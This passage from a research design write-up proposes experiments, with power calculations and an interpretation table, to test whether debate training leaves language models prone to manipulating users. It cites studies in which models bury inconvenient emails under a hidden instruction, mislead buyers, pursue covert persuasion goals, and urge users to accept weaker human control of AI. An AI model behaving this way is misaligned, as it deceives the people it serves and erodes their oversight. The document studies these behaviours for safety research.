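Omitted counter-evidence is the hardest of these to measure, because a short answer has to leave things out. One solution is to give the model a document with equal numbers of points for and against something, and compare the share of each that it mentions:

gap = (points for, mentioned ÷ points for, available) − (points against, mentioned ÷ points against, available).

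Suppose a leaflet lists four benefits and four drawbacks. An answer with two of each has a gap of 0, however brief it is. An answer with all four benefits and one drawback has a gap of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A model with the critic's habits might do the reverse and score −0.75. Researchers should average the absolute gaps, because otherwise a model that oversells half the time and undersells the other half would look balanced. Some imbalance will arise by chance, so the untrained model's average serves as the baseline.

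Zaman and colleagues' inbox task measures nearly the same thing. The model sorts 20 emails for a product manager, and a hidden instruction discourages it from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. The score is the rate at which the model buries important messages on that topic, minus the rate at which it buries other important messages. This experiment could remove the hidden instruction and have the model first recommend something, such as a supplier, then sort an inbox that includes some messages that count against the supplier. A model that had learned to keep unfavourable evidence from a judge might archive more of those messages.

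### Why one task is not enough

Zaman and colleagues tested six models in 13,590 runs of six tasks. The tasks were selling, sorting email, bargaining over tokens, contributing to a common fund, rating candidates as a member of a committee, and debating before a panel of model jurors. The researchers varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how large the incentive was, and how much manipulation would help.

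They then ranked the models on each of the first five tasks by how much each model manipulated when the instructions permitted it. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite, averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of tasks. The model that scored highest in the debates scored lowest in the sales task.

With only six models, a correlation between two tasks would have to reach about 0.89 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the negative correlation between debating and selling (−0.54) could easily be due to chance. The tasks also measure different things, since the debate score was how far the jurors moved, which is closer to persuasive ability, while the sales score was the share of misleading or false answers. And differences among six companies' models cannot show whether training one model would change its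 conduct evenly across tasks. Still, the near-zero average correlation does not support the idea that one test could replace the others.

Akbulut and colleagues' results from real people also varied by subject. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people most in finance and least in health. In the health study, the model that had a covert goal but wasn't told to use manipulative cues was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already leaned towards. Outcomes in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a trial in one country might not predict the results in another.

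Zaman and colleagues also found that when the manipulation concerned facts, as in selling and debating, models were influenced mainly by how much the truth conflicted with their goal. When it concerned the model's own future actions, instructions and incentives mattered more. This pattern held in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task for facts and in all 18 for future actions. But each category had only three tasks, and the pattern was not statistically significant in a test that accounted for this (p = 0.106).

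If the pattern is real, the experiment should include questions with unwelcome answers. A model has little reason to mislead anyone about a product with no defects, so a test that used only good products could miss a dishonest habit. The prompts should also leave out instructions to be honest. The models in the sales task largely obeyed an instruction not to mislead buyers, so that instruction could hide the habit.

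### How many conversations it takes

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, attempts to persuade users of claims about weakening human control of AI rose from 25% to 33%. An experiment on debate training should be able to detect a change of that size. To tell apart two rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 25% and 33%, this gives

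n = 2.80² · (0.1875 + 0.2211) / 0.08² ≈ 500.

Kowal and colleagues' benchmark has 100 claims in each category. With one conversation per claim, a test would detect this difference only about 24% of the time. The rate would have to rise from 25% to about 44% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Running each of 100 claims five times would produce 500 conversations, but they would give less information than 500 different claims. If replies to the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if the conversations were independent, so the 500 conversations give about as much information as 167 independent ones. Testing every version on the same claims recovers some of the loss, since a claim that elicits the behavior in one model will often elicit it in another. Writing more claims would be better, and it is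 practical. Kowal and colleagues generated theirs automatically and then checked them by hand, and a full run of all 600 took about ten minutes on commercial models.

Labelling errors further increase the number of conversations needed. The labelling model agreed with researchers 84% of the time. If it therefore mislabelled 16% of attempts and 16% of other replies, true rates of 25% and 33% would appear as 33% and 38.4%, and each group would need about 1,200 conversations. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately included many borderline replies when they measured agreement.

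The experiment would need several training runs of each kind, because more conversations can't make up for too few runs. Chang and colleagues trained their model once, with a single random seed, so part of the difference they found may be specific to that run. Suppose repeated runs of the same training produced attempt rates with a standard deviation of four percentage points. An eight-point difference between single runs of each kind would then be only 1.4 standard errors, even with unlimited conversations. With five runs of each kind, it would be just over three.

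Experiments with people cost more. Assuming individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a three-point difference between two versions takes about 700 people per group. Testing the four main versions on finance, health and public policy would then need 8,400 people, and testing each version with and without a covert goal would double that number. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people for one model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported a confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points for AI's lead over elite debaters, which indicates the precision to expect from a large trial. Researchers could screen all eight models with simulated users and recruit people only for the most important comparisons.

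### Which result would support which answer

The researchers should decide how they will interpret the results before they run the tests, because with eight models and several measures, some differences will appear by chance.

| Result in ordinary conversations | Answer it would support |
|---|---|
| The debate version argues unasked, invents or omits more than both the untrained version and the one trained on the answer key | Debate training carries over to users |
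| It does so, but less than the consultancy version | Some habits carry over, and an opponent reduces them |
| It does so at least as much as the consultancy version | An opponent in training does not protect users |
| The debate, consultancy and answer-key versions all change by about the same amount | Reinforcement learning in general is the likelier cause |
| The debate version moves people further only when it has a covert goal | Persuasive ability has carried over, but not the propensity to persuade |
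| The habits appear only when generator and critic share weights | The critic's training is the source, and developers could keep it out of the released model |
| The habits appear only in requests that resemble a debate | Debate training affects some users, and ordinary tests would miss it |

To answer "no", the researchers would have to choose the largest increase they are willing to tolerate and show that the true increase is probably smaller. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, because a small experiment would almost always fail to find one. If they chose five percentage points, and both versions really attempted persuasion 25% of the time, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 930 conversations in each group for 80% power. They would need that many for every task, since a "no" for recipes would not cover medical advice.
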